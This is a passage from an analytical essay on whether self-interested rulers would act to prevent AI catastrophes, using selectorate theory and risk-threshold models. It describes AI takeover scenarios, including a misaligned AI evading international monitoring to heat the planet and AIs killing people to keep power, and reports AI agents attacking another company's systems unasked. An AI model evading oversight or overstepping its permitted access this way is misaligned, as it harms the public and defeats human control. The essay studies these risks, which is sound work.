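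The Russian public had much less protection than Putin. ABS-CBN's *Russians were urged to return to normal life, except for Putin* describes a "virus-free bubble" around him that went far beyond what many foreign leaders had. *Putin is in self-isolation due to COVID cases in his inner circle* (Litvinova, 2021) reported in September 2021 that just under 800 Russians were dying of the disease each day, the highest official toll of the pandemic to that point. Hardly any restrictions were in force, and only 27 percent of the population was fully vaccinated. In the first months of the pandemic, the political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya (2020) had judged that the state was not fighting the epidemic to protect people.

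The contrast fits the theory, but it does not show that Putin would have done more for the public without his bubble. Governments had economic reasons to avoid restrictions, and Russia did develop a vaccine and offer it to its citizens. The bubble was also imperfect. In September 2021, Putin said that several dozen people in his inner circle had caught the virus, DW reported. With a deadlier disease, an outbreak that close to him might have killed him, so he would have had more reason to keep infections down nationwide.

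### From extinction to unemployment

The table applies this reasoning to six kinds of harm. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them.

| Harm | What the ruler stands to lose | Protection she can buy for herself | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by misaligned AI | Life and office | None that lasts | Strong motive to prevent it |
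| AI takeover with survivors | Office, perhaps life | None for her office | Equally strong motive |
| Engineered pandemic | Some revenue, perhaps life | Isolation, early vaccines | Shelter first, limited prevention |
| Attacks on power, water and finance | Revenue, means of paying and commanding supporters | Generators, wells, money abroad | Protection for the systems her rule depends on |
| Mass unemployment and unrest | Office, if protests succeed | Police, payments to key groups | Neglect unless unrest threatens her |
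| Gradual disempowerment | Real power, after a period of gains | Uncertain | Little action until late |

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause extinction by destroying the conditions for human life. In a scenario from an analysis in Scientific American, an AI evades international monitoring and arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. That would heat the Earth until people had nowhere left to live, and a bunker would only delay the ruler's death. But according to the same analysis, extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would adapt or recover. A ruler may therefore consider extinction too unlikely to guard against,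 even though it is the catastrophe most certain to reach her.

A takeover is easier to imagine without extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die, with a 25 percent chance that everyone would. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power, or as a side effect of covering the planet with industry. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough to save most of them. The notes put the chance of at least a slight concern at about 85 percent. A commenter who finds the reasoning sensible puts it at no more than 10 to 15 percent, so these numbers are very uncertain.

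On any of these estimates, the ruler loses her office, because the AIs have taken all power. Her chance of dying may also be above average. AIs that killed people to secure their position would have more reason to kill someone who commands an army than to kill a farmer, although they might find her useful as an ally for a time. Even if she survived in a shelter, she would have no country to govern when she came out. Because the theory focuses narrowly on office, it predicts that she would be most careful about this kind of catastrophe, and more careful than many of her subjects.

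Pandemics are different because a ruler can hope to survive one in office. People could use AI to design a dangerous pathogen, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists bioweapons among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring. Suppose the autocrat with $100 billion at stake has a shelter that is certain to work, but a pandemic would still halve her $10 billion annual surplus for three years. She would lose $13.6 billion, so she would spend only $0.3 billion on prevention. That would leave a risk of 7.4 percent, compared with the 1 percent she would accept if the pandemic could kill her.

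Few shelters are that reliable. Putin's quarantine system had to cover doctors, pilots and support staff as well as ministers, and any of them could have infected him. A ruler who must share her shelter with hundreds of people benefits from every infection prevented outside it. Her interest comes closer to the public's as the pathogen becomes more contagious and persistent.

Attacks on power, water or financial systems are usually less dangerous to the ruler's life. She can own generators and wells and keep money abroad, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a financial collapse or communications failure does not by itself imply extinction. A failure at one AI provider could still disrupt many companies at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites data showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses connect to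 their own software.

A ruler with a private generator still needs banks to pay her soldiers and networks to give them orders, and a long collapse would also cut her revenue. The theory therefore predicts that she will protect the systems her rule depends on. The public benefits where it uses the same systems, but a village on a separate grid may get no protection.

Mass unemployment could bring down a government, although it is not in itself an AI catastrophe. The ruler does not suffer the poverty herself, but she has to fear the crowds, as autocrats do after natural disasters. She can pay the police to control them, or pay the groups most able to overthrow her, without helping everyone who has lost a job.

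Whether that would keep her safe depends on how AI affects policing. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, partly because there will be more redundant and disaffected citizens. It adds that autonomous AI agents may break the law or undermine the regime and, unlike people, will not be deterred by the threat of punishment. But if AI lets the state detect and stop protests before they spread, unemployment will threaten the ruler less than it would today, and she will have even less reason to help the unemployed.

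### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and cooperation. This need matters most in an autocracy, where votes count for little, and it weakens as AI replaces people.

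States now depend on people for money, force and administration. Governments tax workers, so they have reason to educate them and let them prosper. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. A rentier government can use that money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and its citizens have less leverage because it doesn't need their taxes.

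Even a totalitarian ruler depends on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while somebody else does. She therefore cannot treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of this restraint. Officials and judges have a subtler influence through how they apply the law to particular cases, and AI could take over much of that work too.

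A small-coalition ruler might welcome all of this. If AI can do the jobs of the generals and officials in her winning coalition, W shrinks and she can keep more of her revenue. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if people can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. The public might also benefit from less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment, because people can be well off while their influence declines.

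They expect the ruler's gains to be temporary for several reasons. States compete, and a government that waits for human approval of each military or economic decision may lose to one that does not. Administration also becomes too fast and complicated for people to check without more AI. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in another. For example, if citizens live on state payments because AI has taken their jobs, they can no longer pressure the state by withholding work or taxes.

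*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a similar situation inside a government, in which officials keep the power to sign while AI infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. A ruler's AI systems might produce three budgets, for example. She can sign any of them, but nobody left on her staff could write a fourth or judge whether it would work. She still holds office, and under selectorate theory she would count as successful if the money keeps coming, even though by any ordinary standard she has lost much of her power.

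In the most extreme version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people also lose the means to live. AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the state preserves itself without regard for human needs, treating people as a security risk. This could happen without any AI planning it, and it could end in human extinction. By that stage, a ruler's position would give her little protection.

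*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence in this way but doubts that leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems did what these leaders wanted. Such leaders could ask a truthful AI whether their choices would cost them control. Only a few dozen people would need to cooperate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever the systems had gained. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

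This objection is fair, because most of the argument about states explains why governments would stop needing citizens, which is not a problem for a ruler. In the oil states used as a comparison, many autocrats have stayed in power for decades. A ruler loses control as well only if competition forces her to give it up or her AI systems serve something other than her. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but also that several parties can lose control at once.

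Whether mass disempowerment harms the ruler too depends largely on whom the AI systems serve. If they are loyal to her and tell her the truth, she keeps her power while her subjects lose what little they had. She would then escape the harm and even benefit from it, so she would have no selfish reason to prevent it. If the systems are not reliably loyal, the harm will eventually reach her, but the early stages may look the same to her.

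Rulers usually look for danger in falling revenue, protests, disobedient officials and plots. During relative disempowerment, all of these may improve. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision and the complexity of legislation. A ruler who is pleased with the results of automation has little reason to collect such figures. English history suggests that rulers do not always lose power unnoticed, since kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution, but those kings faced open opponents rather than a series of useful services.

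*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. This is true if they can still reverse what they have done. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace, so a ruler who waited ten years might find few officers or administrators able to take the work back from AI. She would also have to give power back to the kind of people she had been glad to do without.

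She might even choose automation knowing that she would eventually lose everything. Suppose it raised her annual surplus from $10 billion to $15 billion for ten years, after which she lost everything. If she gave each year nine-tenths the weight of the year before, those ten years would be worth $98 billion to her, against $100 billion for keeping her present surplus indefinitely. If the higher surplus lasted eleven years, automation would be worth $103 billion, and she would choose it. This calculation leaves out what she would pay to stay alive.

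## How much risk of death a selfish ruler would accept

A ruler who automates her government for the sake of eleven rich years knows what she is giving up. More often, she would face only a chance of losing everything and have to decide how large a chance to accept. The argument's second premise, that nothing she could gain from AI would be worth the risk, cannot hold for every risk, because people accept small chances of death for modest rewards whenever they drive to a restaurant.

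### The basic threshold

Let V be what the ruler's life and rule are worth to her now, and G what they would be worth if a dangerous AI project succeeded. V and G measure how much she cares about each outcome rather than dollars, because twice the money is rarely worth twice as much to anyone. Let p be the chance that the project causes a catastrophe that leaves her with nothing. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)G to her and refusing is worth V, so she goes ahead if

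p < 1 − V/G

If success would make her life and rule 25 percent more valuable (G = 1.25V), she accepts any risk of death below 20 percent, and if it would make them twice as valuable, any risk below 50 percent. A citizen whose life would improve by 2 percent accepts a risk of only about 2 percent. At any risk between 2 and 20 percent, the ruler would start a project that the citizen would reject. If citizens would be worse off even when the project succeeds, for example because it makes her rule harsher, they would reject it at any risk.

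A selfish ruler would accept a higher risk of death than the public because she receives more of the gains, not because she ignores the other eight billion deaths. If everyone's life improved by 25 percent, every citizen would accept the same 20 percent risk, and so would a planner who added up the gains and losses of everyone now alive. Only a planner who also counted future generations would be more cautious than the citizens.

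A tiny amount of concern for others would make her far more careful. Suppose she valued each of the other eight billion lives at a billionth of her own, and those people gained nothing from the project. She would then be risking 9V to get 9.25V, and her threshold would fall from 20 percent to less than 3 percent. If she instead cared only about herself and two children, whom she valued as much as herself, the threshold would be about 8 percent, unless the children shared in the prize. The 20 percent threshold therefore applies to a perfectly selfish ruler, and few people are perfectly selfish.

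A ruler would also accept less risk if she doubted that the project would succeed. If she thought it had only an even chance of delivering the 25 percent gain, and would otherwise leave her where she was, she would accept a risk of about 11 percent. She would accept more risk if she thought she might survive a takeover. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might spare people, for the same reason that Olson's settled bandit spares the people he taxes. If she believed this, and thought life under such an AI would be worth half of what she has now, she would accept a 33 percent risk of takeover, provided she was sure of the 25 percent gain if no takeover occurred.

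The risk that matters is the one that remains after she has paid for safety. Suppose, as in the earlier spending example, that she has $100 billion at stake, the initial risk is 10 percent, and k, which measures how expensive safety is, equals $1 billion. If success would raise her stake to $125 billion and she valued every dollar equally, she would spend $2.5 billion on safety and run the project with a remaining risk of 0.8 percent. She would spend slightly more than in the earlier example because the prize gives her more to lose, but the project would expose everyone to a danger that she could have avoided by not starting it.

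Safety improvements can even increase the danger to the public. If researchers reduced a project's risk of catastrophe from 25 percent to 15 percent, a ruler willing to accept up to 20 percent would change her mind and go ahead. The public would then face a 15 percent risk instead of none.

### Why the prize may be largest for small-coalition rulers

If AI replaced a small-coalition ruler's supporters, she would no longer have to pay them. She might also no longer need to persuade anyone, as *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to, and could also use it to make her position permanent.

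Selectorate theory gives a rough estimate of the savings. If AI did everything the ruler's supporters now do, at no cost, she could keep all her revenue. If she also valued every dollar equally and cared only about money, V would be proportional to what she keeps now and G to her whole revenue, so her threshold would equal the share of revenue she now spends on staying in office. In the earlier example with purely private rewards, that share was about 10 percent for a ruler whose coalition made up a thousandth of the selectorate, and about 18 percent for one whose coalition made up half.

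By this measure, a leader with a large coalition has more to gain from ruling alone, because she spends more on her supporters. But courts, legislatures and elections make it harder for a president to rule permanently, while an autocrat may already command the police, the army and the state's computers. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though it warns that AI could make them possible even there. The prize is therefore probably largest in practice for small-coalition rulers, because they face the fewest obstacles to ruling alone, even though they would gain less from it.

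Permanent rule could be worth more than the savings, especially to a ruler in danger of overthrow, but neither is certain. According to 80,000 Hours, AI progress may spread among many companies and countries instead of giving one of them a lasting lead. Even a ruler who wins the race might lose power to the companies that supply her AI. In one 80,000 Hours scenario, a government takes over AI development to stay ahead of China, and the executives whose systems advise it gradually gain control of its decisions.

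### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, an AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

Let v be the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Let g be the growth rate and h the yearly chance of extinction. Another year of running the AI gains g and costs hv, so society should continue as long as

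v < g/h

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is around $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If growth (g) is 10 percent and the risk (h) is 1 percent, g/h is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that v reaches 10.

How rich society must be before it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years, and by then the total risk of extinction is one in three. Under greater risk aversion, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. Economists measure risk aversion with γ (gamma), which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after only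 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

The size of the yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/h would be 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. This holds even under logarithmic utility, where a 1 percent risk justified running it for 40 years.

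Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. The largest acceptable risk is

1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

where U is the total well-being people can expect over time. This has the same form as the ruler's threshold. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest acceptable risk for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and for one that delivers infinite consumption at once, with and without a halving of the death rate.

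| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little to the value of life once γ is 2 or more. With γ at 2, the average American's life is worth 6 on a scale that tops out at 7. Infinite wealth could raise that value by only a sixth, which would justify a one-in-seven risk of death. Jones's figure is half of that because ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway. Under exactly logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to take the lower rows of the table more seriously. *The Economics of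 p(doom)* agrees that a planner with γ above 1 would tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI made the economy grow.

Lower mortality raises the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A person can weigh those extra years directly against a risk of death, and they do not lose value as extra consumption does. So even people who would accept less than a 3 percent risk of death for infinite wealth would accept a risk of more than 25 percent for an AI that cures diseases.

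Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, carries this reasoning much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, namely ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, or about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy at any risk of death below 97 percent, since

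(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The 97 percent limit comes from comparing launching the AI with never launching it. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the best choice is often to delay, typically by less than ten years, or never to launch if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls. The 97 percent also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people gave each year about 3 percent less weight than the one before, the same life expectancies would justify a risk of about 44 percent. If medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit without discounting would be 33 percent.

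Bostrom considers the interests of everyone now alive and leaves out future generations. The same arithmetic applies to a selfish ruler who considers only her own interests. She might also expect to receive any new treatment before anybody else, so she would have less reason than her subjects to doubt that she would benefit.

### The ruler who already has everything

In Jones's model, rich people take fewer risks for money than poor people do, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. A ruler who has everything money can buy should therefore be more cautious than her subjects. With γ at 2, the average American would accept up to a one in seven chance of dying in exchange for infinite wealth. Someone who consumes a thousand times as much would accept only a one in 7,000 chance, because she is already so close to the model's upper limit on well-being.

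Under logarithmic utility, the difference is smaller. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the rich person would accept a risk of about 15 percent and the average American about 28 percent. In both cases, the more discretionary surplus a ruler already keeps, the less a further increase should tempt her. This weakens the calculation in which she accepts a 10 percent risk to stop paying supporters, which assumed that she valued every dollar equally.

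However, permanent power also appeals to a satisfied ruler because it protects her from overthrow. Selectorate theory counts an overthrow as a total loss, so a safer position is equivalent to lower mortality in Jones's model, and the value of that safety does not shrink as she gets richer.

Suppose the ruler cares nothing for additional wealth, gives each year 1 percent less weight than the one before, and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. If AI could halve that chance, she would accept an immediate 25 percent risk of catastrophe. If it could remove the chance altogether, she would accept 50 percent. The result depends heavily on her patience. If she gave each year 10 percent less weight than the one before, as in the earlier examples, she would accept only about 4 percent for halving the yearly chance.

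A ruler who already has great wealth and power would accept little risk of death for more money, but she might accept a much larger risk to keep what she has. Her wealth gives her more reason to care about the future and to want to control it permanently. Which motive is stronger depends on whether she thinks AI would protect her rule and on how far ahead she looks. Small-coalition rulers who feel secure and expect little help from AI should be the most careful.

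### People who warn of catastrophe and keep building

The nearest direct evidence comes from the heads of AI companies. They would die in a human extinction, they can slow or stop their own projects, and they have warned of the danger themselves. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that Jones watched leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI grapple with this dilemma and made his first rough calculations out of curiosity.

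Two of them gave numbers in 2025. In February, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly," which may include outcomes short of extinction. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported in July that Altman thought AI probably would not kill everyone but did not rule it out.

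The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, after former Anthropic safety researchers went public with their fears. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development, partly because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes Altman's view that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that on September 23 both men urged world leaders to cooperate because AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it.

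Estimates of the risk from AI are weak evidence of what anyone believes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) discusses an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. She objects that such figures sound scientific but rest on no data, which is a good reason not to compare them too precisely with the risk of death a person would accept. It is still puzzling that someone who honestly thinks the danger is anywhere near 10 percent would keep developing AI.

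They have continued. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed on the speed of development depend on the whole industry acting. The one step he committed Anthropic to take by itself was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was warning about a race his own company was winning, while it prepared to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

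Amodei has two main replies. The first is that others would build AI anyway and might do it worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His second reply is that Anthropic lowers the total risk. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed. A company that publishes its safety methods and attracts good staff by acting responsibly can push its competitors to do the same. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

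If these replies are correct, the basic threshold does not describe his choice. It compares a dangerous project with a safe alternative, but he does not think he has a safe alternative. Let q be the chance of catastrophe if he stays out and others build AI without him. He should then take part if

p < 1 − (1 − q)V/G

With no personal prize (G = V), a selfish ruler should take part whenever doing so lowers the risk, even from 30 percent to 25 percent. If the prize would make his life 25 percent more valuable and the risk is 10 percent if he stays out, he would accept a risk of up to 28 percent, an increase of 18 percentage points in the total danger. The belief that others will build AI anyway can therefore justify an effort to make it safer, but it can also excuse a gamble for personal gain, and the public cannot easily tell which is happening.

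In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to commentators who suspect that the warnings are a way of making money. Alexander argues that company leaders were issuing the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger similarly describes the company heads as desperate people who are a few years away from building something that scares them. He says they would like someone to defuse the race but generally do not believe this is possible.

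This is probably the most natural reading of their conduct, although commercial motives fit much of it too. It suggests that sincere fear of death does not stop people who believe that others will go ahead regardless. It is harder to know whether they would also gamble if they could stop everyone. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which implies some limit on the risk it would accept but not what that limit is. He also hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and that he has survived cancer himself. Under Jones's model, a risk of more than one in four can be acceptable for this kind of medical benefit.

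Company heads are an imperfect guide to rulers. A company head who stops developing AI still faces the risk from his competitors, whereas a ruler can shut down every AI project in her country and face only the risk from foreign ones. Company heads are also likely to be more optimistic or more willing to take risks, because researchers who find the danger unacceptable tend to leave, as the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Jacob Coxon did before accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Autocrats did not reach office because of their views on AI, but many risked prison or death to gain power, so they may not be unusually careful either.

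### People who do not put survival first

Some people might accept a catastrophe for the sake of something they value more than their lives. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI companies employ some of these people. He is concerned about utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. He thinks that those who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to bring it about.

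Under the threshold formula, someone who considers such a universe a thousand times as valuable as the present world would accept any risk of extinction below 99.9 percent. If she expects happy AIs to inherit the universe even when humans die out, she no longer counts extinction as a total loss and might accept it even if it were certain. A few prominent researchers have expressed some sympathy for such a succession. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

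Utilitarians have a good answer to part of this. We have no reason to expect a misaligned superintelligence to pursue anyone's happiness, even its own. Anyone who wants a universe of happy AIs would therefore have to solve the alignment problem first, and after that there would be little need to sacrifice humanity. Many utilitarians also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. Effective altruism, a movement with strong utilitarian roots, has long treated human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen.

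Jones's results support this answer for people who value human survival. In his model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. Even for infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to about 90 percent, because the extra years of life become so valuable. A utilitarian who is confident that AI will be aligned, and who does not mind whether the happy beings are human, could still be very reckless. This combination of beliefs is unusual, but Hendrycks worries that a few people who hold it might have influence over AI development.

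Ideological fanatics raise a similar problem, but a ruler willing to die for a cause may still want to prevent an AI catastrophe. If she would give her life for her nation, she has a reason to prevent human extinction, because it would destroy the nation too. The same is true of a revolutionary who wants a better society for future generations. Fear for the cause can replace a ruler's fear for herself, and may make her more careful than a purely selfish ruler.

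The dangerous fanatics are those whose cause could outlast humanity, such as believers in a divinely ordained end of the world, and those who see little value in the world as it is. If a ruler values the present order only a tenth as much as the one she hopes AI will bring, she will accept any risk of catastrophe up to 90 percent. She can accept that risk without wanting anyone to die, and the less she values the present world, the less a warning about losing it will move her.

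Fanatics are probably rare among long-serving rulers, because a ruler who spends her revenue on a cause tends to lose her supporters to a rival. If AI systems took over the supporters' work, a fanatic could neglect her supporters and stay in office.

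## Rulers who expect to lose everything anyway: overthrow, foreign rivals and old age

Most rulers cannot count on staying in office. The argument that a selfish ruler would try to prevent an AI catastrophe assumes that she will keep her life and office if no catastrophe occurs. A ruler who expects rebels to kill her next year has much less to lose. Human extinction would be no worse for her than the rebellion, so she might welcome a dangerous AI project that offered some chance of defeating them. A foreign enemy or a fatal illness could make her similarly willing to take the risk.

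### What happens to rulers who lose office

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, studied the fates of leaders who left office between 1919 and 2004. Within a year, 41 percent of the 1,059 non-democratic leaders had gone into exile, been jailed or been killed, compared with 7 percent of the 763 democratic leaders. But most of the 41 percent survived, and civilian dictators fared better than military rulers and monarchs.

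In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) sort more than 3,000 leaders by the size of their winning coalitions. Coups, revolutions and other irregular means removed 46 percent of leaders with the smallest coalitions and 0.7 percent of those with the largest. Foreign powers removed 8 percent of the smallest-coalition leaders and none of the largest-coalition ones. About 15 percent of the smallest-coalition leaders were assassinated, executed or otherwise killed, some after leaving office, compared with 2 percent of the largest-coalition leaders.

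Losing office is therefore much more dangerous for autocrats, but they usually survive it. In the same data, 42 percent of the smallest-coalition leaders lived for at least ten years after leaving office, compared with 49 percent of the largest-coalition leaders. Selectorate theory gives a deposed ruler a payoff of zero, which fits a ruler who faces execution better than one who can expect a comfortable exile. The averages may also be misleading for rulers still in power, because those who expect the worst after losing office have the most reason to hold on to it.

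### Gambling for resurrection

An ice hockey team that is a goal behind in the last minute will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. It will probably concede another goal, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Political scientists say that rulers are "gambling for resurrection" when they do something similar, taking a bad bet because losing it would leave them no worse off than not betting.

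Downs and Rocke (1994) used the idea in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* to explain why a ruler might continue a war that her country would do better to end. Suppose she has a 20 percent chance of keeping office if she makes peace now and 25 percent if she fights on. She will fight on, even if 50,000 of her country's soldiers die as a result.

A dangerous AI project can be the same kind of bet. The threshold for a company head who expects others to build AI anyway applies here too, if q now stands for the chance that, without the project, somebody overthrows the ruler and she loses everything. If success would remove that danger and make her life and rule worth G instead of V, she goes ahead if

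p < 1 − (1 − q)V/G

p is the chance that she loses everything after going ahead, whatever the cause. The table shows the largest risk she would accept if success made her life and rule 25 percent more valuable (G = 1.25V). In the last column, she also faces a 15 percent chance that a rival's AI will cause a catastrophe if she holds back, and she believes finishing first would prevent this.

| Chance of overthrow without the project | No danger from a rival's AI | 15% danger from a rival's AI |
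|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 32% |
| 20% | 36% | 46% |
| 40% | 52% | 59% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% |

A ruler with a 40 percent chance of being overthrown would accept a project that is more likely than not to kill everyone. The public doesn't share her reason for accepting it, because a coup against her would do most people little harm and might even help them. A rival's AI, however, threatens the public as well as the ruler.

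However, a 40 percent chance of losing everything is very high. Even if exile and jail count as total losses, a ruler with average prospects in Debs and Goemans's data would face that chance only if she were almost certain to lose office. Exile with a fortune is much better than death. If she expected life after office to be worth half what she has now, a 40 percent chance of overthrow would raise her threshold to 36 percent instead of 52 percent. Offering threatened rulers a safe way out could therefore make everyone safer, though it would also let some escape punishment for their crimes.

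The higher thresholds also depend on AI being able to save her. If she would face the same 40 percent chance of overthrow after the project succeeded, both choices would lose value in the same proportion, and her threshold would return to 20 percent. If success halved the chance of overthrow, her threshold would be 40 percent. A ruler who expects to lose everything has a reason to take a reckless risk only if it might save her in time. A project that needs five more years cannot stop a coup next month. She would be most tempted when the project was nearly finished and promised something she could use at once, such as surveillance that finds plotters or weapons that do not need loyal soldiers.

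### Foreign rivals

Governments also race to build AI because they fear what their rivals would do with it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that states care above all about their own survival. For such a state, being at a rival's mercy is as bad as human extinction.

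They illustrate this with a country that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build superintelligence if the country holds back, which would end in either loss of control or the rival's supremacy. The country will go ahead, even though doing so might destroy humanity. The threshold formula gives the same answer even if the country expects no prize.

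Katzke and Futerman nevertheless argue that a race defeats its own purpose. A superintelligence that could overpower every army would be disastrous if it escaped control. To get that far ahead of other countries' AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw the project nearing completion might attack the data centres first. Even if the country building it avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home.

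They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let c be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

10c > 2c + (1 − c)

which is true whenever c is above 11 percent. An agreement could therefore survive quite unreliable inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and either would cheat if it could. The low figure of 11 percent depends on mutual restraint being worth ten times as much as a race. If restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to see a better than even chance that the other was complying.

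This model treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive. But a ruler also has enemies at home, who can change the problem she faces. Suppose racing carries a 30 percent chance of ruin, and the prize and the danger from her rival's AI are the same as in the table. If she is safe at home, she faces a trust dilemma. She holds back if her rival does, because she would accept only a 20 percent risk, and she races if he does, because she would then accept up to 32 percent.

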